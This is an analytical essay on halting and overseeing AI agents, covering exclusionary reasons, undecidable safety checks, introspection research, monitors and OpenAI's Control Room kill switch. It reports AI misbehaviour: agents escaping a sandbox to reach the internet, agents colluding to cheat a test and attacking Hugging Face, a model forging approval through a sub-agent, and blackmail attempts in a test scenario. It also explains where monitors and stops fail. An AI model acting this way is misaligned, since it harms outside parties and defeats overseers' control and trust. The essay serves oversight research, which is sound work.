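So far the agent has had to work out for itself that it should stop. It shouldn't need to do that when the manager orders it to stop. Joseph Raz, in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), describes a soldier who receives an order to take a tradesman's van. A friend gives him good arguments against taking it. The soldier thinks the friend may be right, but also that the order means it isn't for him to decide. Raz concludes that an order is both a reason to do the thing ordered and a reason not to act on certain other reasons. He calls the second kind an exclusionary reason.

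An agent that maximises expected value has no obvious way to treat an order as a reason to disregard other reasons. The off-switch agent treats an order as evidence about what the manager wants. A designer could instead make obedience valuable in itself, say by adding 50 points for stopping on command, but the agent would then carry on whenever it expected to gain more than 50 points. An agent with an exclusionary reason to stop would leave that gain out of the calculation, however large it was.

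The best defence of the maximiser is that it could adopt a policy of obeying, because obeying does better on average than judging each case. Raz justifies authority in much the same way in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), where he argues that an authority is normally legitimate if people who follow it act better on the reasons that already apply to them than they would by following their own judgement. But a maximiser that recalculates at every step will drop the policy as soon as an exception looks better than obeying. Nayebi's ranked objectives prevent this only while the task's value stays under its assumed limit, because they outweigh the other reasons instead of excluding them.

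Making a person's orders binding also helps her only if she refuses requests when she should. Nayebi proves that deferring to people and benefiting them are logically independent. In his example, acting is worth −2 to the person and shutting down is worth −1, but she approves every request. The perfectly deferential agent asks, receives permission and does the more harmful thing. In another case, an agent disables its off switch without asking and does some good.

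Raz thought that orders exclude some considerations but not all. He distinguished great mistakes from clear ones, such as an error in a long sum that someone can see without adding it up again. An agent might likewise be allowed to question an order that is plainly garbled. Orders to stop need fewer exceptions than orders to act, because stopping usually does less harm than acting wrongly. But if an agent is moving records between two databases, halting at the wrong moment could leave a record in neither.

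### Judging that one should stop and carrying on

Suppose the agent writes "these look like live records, so I should stop" and then deletes the next one. In people, philosophers call this weakness of will, and it has puzzled them because it seems that anyone who really thought stopping was better would stop. Donald Davidson's *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970) proposes a solution that distinguishes the judgement that stopping is better given all the reasons considered from the unqualified judgement that stopping is better. Only the unqualified judgement is tied to action. The weak-willed person makes the first judgement but fails to infer the unqualified one from it, which is irrational but not contradictory.

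R. M. Hare had taken a stricter view in *The Language of Morals* (1952). He argued that someone who sincerely accepts that he ought to do something does it if he can, so a person who could do it but doesn't was insincere in saying he ought to. This is more convincing about models than about people, because the computation that selects a model's next action need not follow the reasoning the model has written.

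The two accounts suggest different repairs. If Davidson's account is right about the agent, its judgement that it should stop is genuine but doesn't lead it to stop, so the runtime could halt it whenever its reasoning reaches that conclusion. If Hare's account is right, the agent's written reasoning may be a poor guide to what governs its actions. Under either account, a runtime could reasonably halt when the agent writes that it should stop, because an unnecessary pause does little harm. But it couldn't treat the absence of such a statement as permission to continue.

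### A standard that can be tested

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza offer a standard that doesn't require a view on what goes on inside an agent. They ask whether the mechanism that produced an action responds to reasons, which involves two abilities. Receptivity is the ability to recognise reasons, in a pattern that makes sense and includes some moral reasons. Reactivity is the ability to act on those reasons.

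Both parts can be tested experimentally. A tester could build 100 versions of the database that contain live records, varying how many there are, how the evidence shows they are live, and how close the agent is to finishing. For each version, she records whether the agent identifies the live records as a reason to stop and whether it stops. Suppose one agent identifies the reason in 95 versions and stops in 60, while another identifies it in 60 and stops in all of those. Both stop equally often, but the first needs to give the reason more weight, while the second needs to recognise it more often. An agent that stops for ten live records but continues for a hundred has a different fault, because its receptivity follows no sensible pattern. The tester also needs versions with no live records, because otherwise an agent that always stops would get a perfect score.

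Fischer and Ravizza require much less reactivity than a runtime needs. They count a mechanism as reactive enough if it would act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in at least one possible situation. Alfred Mele objected with the example of a man whose fear of open spaces has kept him indoors for years. The man meets the requirement because he would leave if the house caught fire, yet he hardly seems in control when he misses his daughter's wedding next door. Whether or not he is to blame, a designer can't accept an agent that stops only in extreme cases, so she has to require regular reactivity too. Even then, she can test only finitely many cases, and the agent may be following one of Kripke's rival rules, which would give different results in cases she didn't test.

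### What no checker can decide

An alternative to testing is to examine the agent's program and prove that it will never do wrong, but two theorems limit how generally this can be done. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will halt. Suppose a checker H could. Then somebody could write a program D that applies H to D's own code, runs for ever if H outputs "halts", and halts if H outputs "runs for ever". H would be wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs have or that none have.

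Nayebi applies this to an agent that an attacker has altered in some unknown way. He asks whether a given agent, in a given environment, has any chance of ever violating corrigibility. For any program P, one can build an agent that only runs P and then, if P halts, performs one forbidden action. A checker that could always determine whether such an agent will misbehave could also determine whether any program halts, which Turing proved impossible. Nayebi shows that the question remains undecidable even if the checker can use proposed methods for supervising capable AI, such as having two models debate in front of a judge.

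A search through every possible course of events will eventually find an instance of misbehaviour if the agent is capable of it. Otherwise the search never ends, and no general procedure will confirm in every such case that the agent can't misbehave.

With a limit on the number of steps, the question becomes decidable because one can simulate everything that might happen. That can still take too long, because ten possible turns at each of 20 steps give 10²⁰ courses to simulate. Nayebi therefore proposes to sample runs, add random noise to each result to protect users' privacy, and declare the agent safe if the average rate of violations is below a quarter. He defines a safe agent as one with zero probability of a violation within the limit, but an agent that deleted a live record in one run out of ten would average about 0.1 and pass. The test as he describes it separates agents that never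 misbehave from agents that nearly always do, and is much weaker in between. Testing also requires a faithful simulation of the office, which nobody has. Even with one, and without the noise, a tester who tolerates no violations would need about 30,000 clean runs to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000.

These theorems rule out any single procedure that gives the right answer for every agent, but a particular agent may still be easy to check. For example, an agent with read-only access to a database can't delete anything from it, whatever program the agent runs. Nayebi concludes that overseers must restrict the kinds of agent they allow, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on layers of detection and response. He considers the first unlikely in practice, although companies already do a modest version of it by limiting permissions.

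A runtime also does not have to answer every question. It can allow a step only when it can prove the step safe, and stop otherwise. Because safety is undecidable in general, such a runtime will sometimes stop when it didn't need to. No design can eliminate these needless stops. If a reliable checker failed to clear only a finite number of safe agents, somebody could list those as exceptions, run a search for violations alongside the checker, and decide every case, which undecidability rules out. But how often an office agent meets a step that nobody can prove safe depends on engineering rather than logic.

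### The cost of stopping when in doubt

Suppose the wholesaler's agent takes 1,000 steps a day, one of which would do harm, and the checker never clears a harmful step. The number of needless stops then depends on how many of the 999 safe steps the checker can prove safe. The last column is calculated assuming that the checker's failures to prove safe steps safe are independent of each other.

| Safe steps the checker can clear | Needless stops per day | Share of stops that prevent harm | Chance that a harmless 200-step task runs through without a stop |
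|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 50 | 2% | 0.004% |
| 99% | about 10 | 9% | 13% |
| 99.9% | about 1 | 50% | 82% |

A checker that clears only 95% of safe steps makes long tasks practically impossible to finish unattended. If each stop takes the manager three minutes and her time costs £40 an hour, 51 stops a day cost £102. That expense is worthwhile if it prevents the deletion of live orders, but not if it only prevents a misnamed spreadsheet. A sensible runtime would therefore require proof only for steps that could do serious or irreversible harm. When it can't prove a step safe, it could also set that record aside and let the agent continue with the others.

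The figures also assume that the manager is still reading the requests by the fifty-first.

### Whether a model can report on its own state

A runtime could save some of this effort by asking the agent whether something is wrong. That helps only if the agent's answer depends on what is going on inside it. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this on nine of Anthropic's Claude models. He recorded a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing its output, as it processed a request to talk about a particular word. He then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern that represented that word. Finally, he added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought.

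Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the word in about 20% of trials, and only when the pattern was injected at a suitable strength about two thirds of the way through the model. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, so that it couldn't have inferred the answer from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, the models in public use never reported one. The injected patterns didn't shift Opus 4.1's answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions, so they weren't simply making it more likely to say yes.

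At these rates, a model's silence gives almost no reassurance. If 1% of runs contained such a disturbance and the model noticed one in five, a "no" would lower the chance of a disturbance only from 1% to 0.8%. An alarm is harder to interpret, because a hundred trials without a false alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3%, and at that rate only about 6% of alarms would be genuine. A rate that high is less likely given that Uzay Macar and Li Yang (2026) found no false alarms in open models either, across several wordings and dialogue formats. They also found that models lack this ability after their initial training on text and gain it during the later training that turns them into assistants, so a change in that later training might weaken it.

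An agent at work gets no warning that somebody may tamper with its activations. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only whether Opus 4.1 was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection. The set-up is also artificial, and noticing a planted word is different from noticing that a customer record is live.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with large open models and found that the models can detect an anomaly even when they can't reliably identify it. Detection alone could be enough for a runtime that stops first and investigates afterwards, but the manager would need another way to work out what to investigate.

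In another experiment, Lindsey forced a random word into the model's answer and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model called it an accident. If he had first injected the pattern for that word into the model's earlier activations, it more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for choosing it. Its answer therefore drew on a trace of what it had intended, not only on guesswork, but the reason it gave was false. An agent that has deleted a live order may also give a fluent but false explanation.

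### Thoughts that a model could voice but doesn't

A runtime might instead read the agent's internal state directly. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published a method for finding words that a model is disposed to say, whether or not it says them. A model processes text in layers, and at layer ℓ and position t its state is a long list of numbers, hₗ,ₜ. They measured how a small change in that state affects the final layer at the same and later positions t′, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

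Jₗ = E[∂h_final,ₜ′ / ∂hₗ,ₜ]

Multiplying a state by Jₗ, and then by the table the model uses to turn its final state into word scores, gives a ranked list of words. The averaging picks out what the state tends to make the model say across contexts. The part of the model's state that a few such words can describe accounts for at most 10% of the state's variation.

This small part carries out much of the model's reasoning. Given the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 represented "spider" internally before it answered 8. When the researchers replaced the internal "spider" with "ant", it answered 6. Across 50 prompts that each involved one unspoken step like this, replacing the internal word produced the answer that fit the new word in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

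Other abilities bypass it. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still detected the change of language when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish. Similarly, an agent might detect that a record is odd without having the concept "live customer" available for its reasoning.

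The method is also relevant to weakness of will. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, then forced it to begin an answer with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in its internal state. The model still argued for the forced option in 88% of cases, compared with 3% after a forced factual error or a preference that was plainly wrong for somebody else. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had a sub-agent approve its action and used the approval as if a person had given it. "Fake" and "fraud" appeared in its internal state as it wrote the message, and "unsafe" appeared as it acted.

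The readout shows that the word was available to the model, but not that the model judged the action unsafe and did it anyway. A model can represent a danger as a topic without drawing any conclusion from it, and Davidson's account would apply only if the model had concluded that the action was unsafe.

A further experiment shows why it matters that an agent stops for the right reason. In a test scenario that invites blackmail, Sonnet 4.5 never attempted it in 180 runs. When the researchers suppressed words such as "fake" and "fictional" inside the model, it attempted blackmail in 13 runs. It still refused on ethical grounds in most runs, but some of its good behaviour had depended on suspecting a test. That part would disappear in a real office, and the researchers could not have detected it by counting correct refusals in the original test.

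There is also some evidence that what a model would say about its reasons can change what it does. The researchers took unfinished tasks, added a question asking Haiku 4.5 to pause and reflect on its principles, and trained it only on the reflection. Its behaviour improved on tasks where nobody interrupted it, and suppressing the new internal words largely reversed the improvement. Hare's lip service therefore does not fully explain what a model says about its reasons, at least after such training.

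Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that all misaligned reasoning is visible in this way. A sufficiently practised habit might bypass the readout, as the detection of the French sentence did, and the basic method covers only concepts that correspond to a single unit of the model's vocabulary. Anthropic was also studying its own models. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) provided some outside scrutiny in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, and their questions helped shape the research, but this is not an independent replication.

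### A monitor made from the same model

A common alternative is to have a second model monitor the agent. Suppose each misses a stop condition in 10% of cases. If their failures are independent, both miss it in only 1% of cases, but if the monitor misses 70% of the cases that the agent misses, both miss it in 7%, and adding the monitor helps very little.

There is good reason to expect such an overlap when the monitor is built from the same model as the agent. It has learned from the same data what a test record looks like, so if it reads the same misleading name, it will probably reach the same conclusion. It may also judge the agent's work too leniently. Lindsey cites a study in which models' ability to recognise their own text correlated with a preference for it, although another study found no consistent self-recognition. The sub-agent that approved Opus 4.6's action shows a further risk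 that the agent may control what its supposed supervisor is for.

How much the overlap matters depends on which kind of recognition has failed. A copy that starts afresh may detect a payment that the agent overlooked after hours of work. It helps less if the agent misclassified the record, unless it receives evidence that the agent lacked, such as the bank's list of this month's payments. If the model has never learned why live orders matter, the copy hasn't either. The copy is most useful as a monitor when the agent has seen the reason to stop and carried on, because it has no task to finish and its only job can be to stop the agent.

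The manager can measure the overlap by planting 200 live records among test data. She then takes the records the agent fails to spot and counts how many the copy also misses. If the agent misses 20, an independent monitor with a 10% failure rate should miss about two of those. If the copy misses 14 of the 20, she would do better to replace it with a few lines of code that look up every record in the accounts before anyone deletes it.

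## Stopping a model from outside: OpenAI's Control Room

When a monitor or a manager decides that an agent must stop, some mechanism has to stop it. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI training run continued for about two and a half hours after the alarm, even though the company had a monitor watching the run, staff on call and an automatic stop. On 9 November the company announced Control Room, a central service that can cut a research job off from the model it uses. Control Room tests the assumption that a stop works regardless of the agent's goals.

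### The run that did not stop

The model was working on an information-search task in a sandbox that was supposed to have no internet access. It found a gap in the sandbox's network restrictions and sent questions to a chatbot outside it. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the timeline from OpenAI's incident report. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

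Stopping an agent involves detecting the problem, deciding to intervene and enforcing the decision. Detection took 12 of the roughly 162 minutes. The other 150 are harder to divide between deciding and enforcing, because the failed automatic stop also delayed the decision. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that the failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". The confusion is understandable, since someone who expects dangerous runs to stop automatically may assume that a run still going is harmless. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that staff were expected to pause an activity unless they could dismiss the alert within 30 minutes. If that rule covered this run, stopping it took far longer than OpenAI allowed.

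If the automatic stop had worked within 35 seconds of the alert, the limit OpenAI now gives for Control Room, the run would have ended less than 13 minutes after the first query. Detection would then have taken about 95% of that time, so any further improvement would have to come mainly from faster detection. In the monitoring system OpenAI had described in August, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or unit of text, and pass possible problems to more thorough automated investigators. An alert can still take minutes despite these frequent checks.

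### The terms for starting again

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for the second time in less than three months. The first pause followed the Hugging Face incident in July, and the company announced tighter controls in August. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concludes that those controls were insufficient. OpenAI said it would resume training only after confirming that the gap was closed and doing more red-teaming, which means attacking its own systems to find weaknesses.

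OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, but did not publish its account until 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The main new condition was that frontier models would train without live internet access. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents, OpenAI Is Now Training Its* (2026) describes the replacement, an "offline world" of saved web pages in which agents can practise browsing. Agents may communicate only with other agents that have been approved. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the block will stay until OpenAI considers its safeguards adequate. OpenAI permanently stopped training the model that had escaped.

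After July, OpenAI had kept a few connections open for purposes such as logging and authentication. In red-teaming before the restart, its agents gained limited internet access through weaknesses in almost every one of these services. However, the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's summary that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitor".

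This modest claim allows for routes that are hard to find and for routes that agents could use even if the monitor detected them. In the second case, safety depends on the response to the alert, which failed in September. OpenAI says it also improved its shutdown systems before the restart, though it did not announce Control Room until more than five weeks later.

### How a job loses access to the model

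Inference means producing output from a trained model, and the inference engine is the software that runs the model on its processors. A research job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation, is a separate program that sends requests to the engine. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes how Control Room sits between the research job and the engine.

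1. A researcher starts a job. Its code registers with Control Room under an approved safety case, a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the work is safe enough to carry out.
2. Control Room records the job and returns an identifier.
3. Whenever the job needs output from the model, its code sends the engine a request with this identifier attached.
4. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue, and runs the model only if the answer is yes.
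5. If a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped. The engine then refuses the job's requests.

An agent needs new output from the model to choose each action, so when a job gets no output, its agents can't make new decisions. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that one stop order covers every model and engine working under the same identifier. A single order can therefore halt 500 agents that belong to one job, but if a researcher has spread them over 50 jobs, whoever orders the stop has to find all 50 identifiers.

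With the safety case, Control Room controls which jobs may start as well as which must end. The check on starting depends on the approved argument being correct. A safety case for the September run could have stated, in good faith but wrongly, that the sandbox had no route to the internet.

OpenAI put the check in the engines instead of having the researchers' own code look for a stop order and end the job. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that many different people write and change the researchers' code, so a safety check there would exist in many versions, and any edit could break one of them. The engines have far fewer code paths, and those are uniform and centrally maintained. If 400 job programs each had a 0.5% chance of containing a broken check, an average of two would ignore a stop order, and nobody would know which ones.

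Another reason to keep the check out of the job's code is that an agent may be able to influence the program it runs in. An agent that can't reach the engine or Control Room can't interfere with its own shutdown, just as MuZero can't. But it may still be able to affect whether anyone orders the stop, by hiding its activity from the monitor.

### Why the stop takes up to 35 seconds

The delay comes from caching, which means storing a recent answer and reusing it. Suppose 1,000 engines each handle 20 requests a second for one job. If they checked with Control Room before every request, they would send 20,000 queries a second. If each engine reuses a "yes" for 35 seconds, together they send about 29 a second.

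Caching permissions also delays the effect of a stop order. An engine that received permission one second before the order can keep producing output for another 34 seconds. If only one engine serves the job and the order comes at a random moment, the average delay is 17.5 seconds. With more engines, the job keeps some access until the last stored permission expires. For n engines whose permissions expire independently, the average delay is 35n/(n + 1) seconds, or almost 32 seconds with ten engines. These figures assume that each permission lasts 35 seconds and that caching accounts for the whole delay.

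OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero. Control Room could send stop orders straight to the engines instead of waiting for them to check. But an order can get lost, and the engine would then keep running. A careful designer would also use permissions that expire, which are slower but safer because an engine that loses contact soon has to stop.

Thirty-five seconds is a great improvement on two and a half hours, but it is still far longer than the wholesaler's agent would need to delete its forty files. This kind of stop suits misbehaviour that develops over minutes or hours, like the September run. To prevent a single fast, irreversible action, the runtime has to check it beforehand, as *AgentWall*'s policy engine does.

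The 35 seconds also start only when Control Room receives the order. CIOL points out that OpenAI has published no independent measurements of the system under different conditions, and no figures on how often it has stopped jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms. The limit is therefore OpenAI's own claim. It is plausible, since engineers can set how long a cache lasts, but a maximum is a strong claim because it must hold in every case. If the order arrives while a model is in the middle of a long answer, for example, the limit holds only if the engine can also cut that answer off.

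### What happens when the safeguard fails

Control Room is fail-closed, so if the service goes down, the engines reject all requests until it returns. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this already applied to frontier research at the time of the announcement and was to cover other research within days.

Under Control Room, a run ends by default unless a working mechanism keeps it going, whereas in September the run continued by default until a working mechanism ended it. An attacker who disabled the service could halt OpenAI's research but could not free an agent from control.

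The protection interrupts research whenever Control Room is down. If the service were available 99.9% of the time, research would stop for almost nine hours a year. OpenAI says it built Control Room to keep working when other systems fail, which should make outages rarer. Still, after a few outages somebody may propose an exception for urgent jobs, which would create a way around the stop.

Fail-closed design also protects against only one kind of failure. If Control Room keeps running but wrongly returns "yes" for a stopped job, the engines will keep producing output. According to The Insider, another model monitors the training of every frontier model and can order a stop itself. If that monitor crashes and permission doesn't depend on it, the job continues unmonitored. A designer could close this gap by having the monitor regularly report that it is working and withdrawing permission when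 the reports stop. That would not help if the monitor runs normally but misses the problem.

### What continues after a stop

Control Room cuts off the model's output, but the job's own code keeps running. Suppose the wholesaler's agent has written and started a short program that emails a wrong price list to 2,000 customers, one per second. Someone notices after 60 messages and orders a stop. Even if the model produces nothing more, the program will send the other 1,940, because it runs without the model. To halt it, somebody has to end the program or block its access to the mail server.

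Stopping the model also doesn't undo what it has already done. The 60 customers keep their wrong prices, just as the outside chatbot in September kept the questions it had received. NDTV notes that the system doesn't prevent a model from attempting something risky.

Stopping a model during training also raises the question of what the model learns from the stop. In Orseau and Armstrong's terms, Control Room is closer to cutting a robot's power than to making it stand still, because the model's output ceases. If researchers later used the interrupted attempts as training data and counted them as failures, the model could learn to avoid whatever had led to the stop, which might be the misbehaviour or might be getting noticed. OpenAI avoided this problem in September by abandoning the model.

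### How far Control Room is outside the model's control

Many safeguards for agents are instructions to the model or filters in the same program as the agent, so anything that influences the agent may also affect them. An authorisation layer that the agent can't bypass must run as a separate process and check each action beforehand, on the only path by which the action can happen. Actions must stay blocked when the layer can't decide on a request or is down entirely. The layer must also leave signed evidence that people outside the system can verify.

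Control Room meets the separation requirement well because the service, the engine and the job are separate pieces of software. It also refuses everything when the service is down.

Control Room's check comes before the model's output, but it applies to the job rather than to each action. While a job has permission, a request that leads to an attack passes just as one that leads to a harmless summary does. Every engine that can run the model must take part, or the model could run without the check. OpenAI sensibly keeps looking for models running outside the system, thereby acknowledging that this could happen. Control Room couldn't stop a model whose files somebody had copied to another company's computers.

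Control Room's main weakness is the evidence it offers outsiders. It records which jobs it has stopped, but the record belongs to OpenAI, so an outsider who wanted to know whether OpenAI stopped a dangerous job promptly or ignored an alarm for an hour would have to rely on OpenAI's account.

The system also covers only research. Raj reports that the models OpenAI serves to customers run on more centralised infrastructure, which already had a way to withdraw them. Stopping the wholesaler's agent, which uses a released OpenAI model, would therefore depend on those older systems and on her own interrupt key.

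### Who should be able to order a stop

American lawmakers began proposing mandatory kill switches after the July incident, and their proposals differ mainly over who decides when to use them. Stan describes the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the companies in control of the switch. Senator Rand Paul blocked Kennedy's bill in September. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order on 18 September that instructs officials to work towards a switch for the most advanced models, with regular tests to check that it works.

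During the September run, OpenAI's own staff were confused about whether the run should end, even with the alert in front of them. A government department would start with less information and would probably take longer to decide. Its power to order a stop would matter more when a company knew of a danger and refused to stop, perhaps because a competitor was close behind, since a faster switch would not help in that case.

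Experts also doubt that a switch would work on a large model in public use. Such a model runs in data centres around the world, some of which the company may not control, and the system is built so that no single failure can bring it down. Control Room is a partial answer because it deliberately creates a single point of failure. OpenAI can do this for its own research machines, but if it did the same for a service that businesses rely on, every fault in the switch would interrupt the service for all of them.

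Such side effects are one argument against kill switches. The UK government has rejected a statutory kill switch. In November 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that shutdowns harm unrelated services. If 10,000 companies use one model and an agent at one of them goes wrong, withdrawing the model also cuts off the other 9,999, which may include a pharmacy that uses it to check prescriptions.

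Stopping a single job, as Control Room does, avoids most of this harm when the problem is confined to that job. If the fault is in the model itself, all the other jobs still have it. OpenAI's 11-day pause was the broader kind of stop, and it was tolerable because the work it interrupted was research. A law that requires only "a kill switch" would not specify which kind, though the two have very different drawbacks.

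Another proposal is for stand-down drills, in which an organisation rehearses a shutdown before it needs one. What happened in September supports this, since a drill might have revealed that the automatic stop was broken and that staff didn't know what to do when it failed. But a few successful drills prove little about reliability, since even twelve in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a stop that fails about one time in five. Engineers can test the mechanism far more often by starting harmless jobs and stopping them automatically. Drills are more useful for testing how staff respond, particularly if they aren't told in advance.

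### When stopping does the damage

Stopping an agent can be dangerous. Suppose the wholesaler's agent is moving 10,000 orders from an old database to a new one, and a stop takes effect after 4,000. The warehouse reads only the new database, so 6,000 orders are missing from its lists, while the sales office is still changing orders in the old one. The code that is still running may wait indefinitely for an answer from the model, or it may keep copying orders without the checks the model was supposed to make.

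The manager's decision then depends on what the stop costs. Suppose stopping the agent would make deliveries late, costing £3,000, but would prevent £100,000 of damage if the agent were misbehaving. Stopping is worthwhile if the probability of misbehaviour is above 3%. If a stop cost only £100, the threshold would be 0.1%, and she could act on much weaker alarms without first checking whether they were genuine.

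Most of that harm is avoidable. The agent can first copy all the orders while the old database stays in use. Once a separate program has confirmed that every order has arrived, including the latest changes, the office switches to the new database and only then deletes the old one. The switch should be a transaction, a group of changes that the database either completes or cancels as a whole. Stopping the agent before the switch then wastes little more than time.

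Some work can't be arranged this way, and the agent may need time to reach a safe stopping point. A fixed program outside the agent's control should define those points and the longest permitted wait, and cut the agent off when that time is up. If the agent decided when it had finished, an agent that preferred to carry on could always find one more thing to complete.

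## What logs and replay can prove: the audit of the Hugging Face incident

In late July and August 2026, OpenAI let outside researchers examine its records of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Their audit bears on the runtime's assumptions that the record is complete and that re-running a decision shows why the agent made it.

### The attack and its auditors

In early July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, so many agents had an impossible task. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they figured out how to leave messages for one another and began looking for ways to cheat together.

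The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed an automated scorer would read the transcripts of their runs and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified weakness. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. On 11 July hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and on 13 July Hugging Face shut them out.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI and two research organisations published their findings on 26 August, but that OpenAI left some matters undisclosed. The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had used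 the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

OpenAI had a good deal of control over the audit. It set the period under review, could remove any non-public information, and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The agreed questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how training had produced the behaviour. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. It also admits that worry about deterring other companies from inviting investigators affected its judgement during drafting and editing, though it stands by its findings.

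On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for these terms and wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US National Transportation Safety Board, required by law if necessary. The restrictions matter most for questions about causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation should examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, which could take weeks or months.

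### Counting agents and messages

The auditors worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. To find the agents that had used the board, OpenAI searched its transcripts for the board's name and found 1,196 runs between 7 and 13 July. Another auditor could apply the same simple criterion.

Counting messages was harder, because most of the 1.2 million entries on the board were fragments of files. METR's programs assembled about a million fragments into roughly 6,000 files and recognised about 63,000 other messages. METR estimates that the remaining entries contain a few thousand more messages and a few hundred more files, which brings the total above 70,000. A second method used what the agents wrote and read in their transcripts and gave about 110,000 messages. METR thinks this figure is too high, largely because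 it includes messages that agents tried and failed to post.

The number of attackers depends partly on judgement, because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and classified whether each agent had taken part. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR could check only a small share of the classifications by hand.

The best check on the records was to compare them with each other. During its second visit, METR had only about 285 transcripts. It drew 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen concerned Hugging Face, and METR could trace only three of those to an agent in its transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. OpenAI then supplied the larger set of transcripts, and in a new sample of 100 messages METR found the exact action behind 93 and the probable author of six more.

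METR concludes that the agents in its collection produced well over 95% of the board's activity, but its transcripts contain only a bit over 90% because some transcripts end early or have gaps. With a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the lower figure is about 86% to 97%. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent looked up the time. In tests, these estimates were typically off by 12 seconds, but the worst was off by nine hours.

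### What an audit has to answer

Being able to count what happened is only part of an audit. Nian, Yuan and colleagues describe the rest in terms of the verdict an auditor wants to reach. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five conditions:

- Action recoverability: the record contains the actions that matter, in enough detail to reconstruct them.
- Lifecycle coverage: it also contains the steps around them, such as retries, refusals and approvals.
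- Policy checkability: an auditor can decide from the record whether an action complied with a rule.
- Responsibility attribution: she can trace the action back through tools and other agents to whoever started it.
- Evidence integrity: she can tell whether anyone has altered the record.

A log can easily lack policy checkability. Suppose the wholesaler's rule is that files may be deleted only with the manager's consent, and the log lists every deletion but has no field for consent. An auditor can't tell from the log whether the agent complied, and more entries of the same kind wouldn't help. Nian and colleagues prove that whenever a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, compliance is undecidable from the record.

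Nian and colleagues support their case for auditable agents with three sets of results. The first is a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, which found 617 security weaknesses, 269 of them critical. They acknowledge that the scan measures security and not auditability, so it is indirect evidence that good records are rare. The second comes from Aegis, a program that checks and records each action before it runs, which added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. Since a model often takes seconds to produce its output, this delay is a poor reason not to keep such a record. Aegis also stopped all 48 attacks in a test set, though those attacks were chosen in advance, and it wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless actions.

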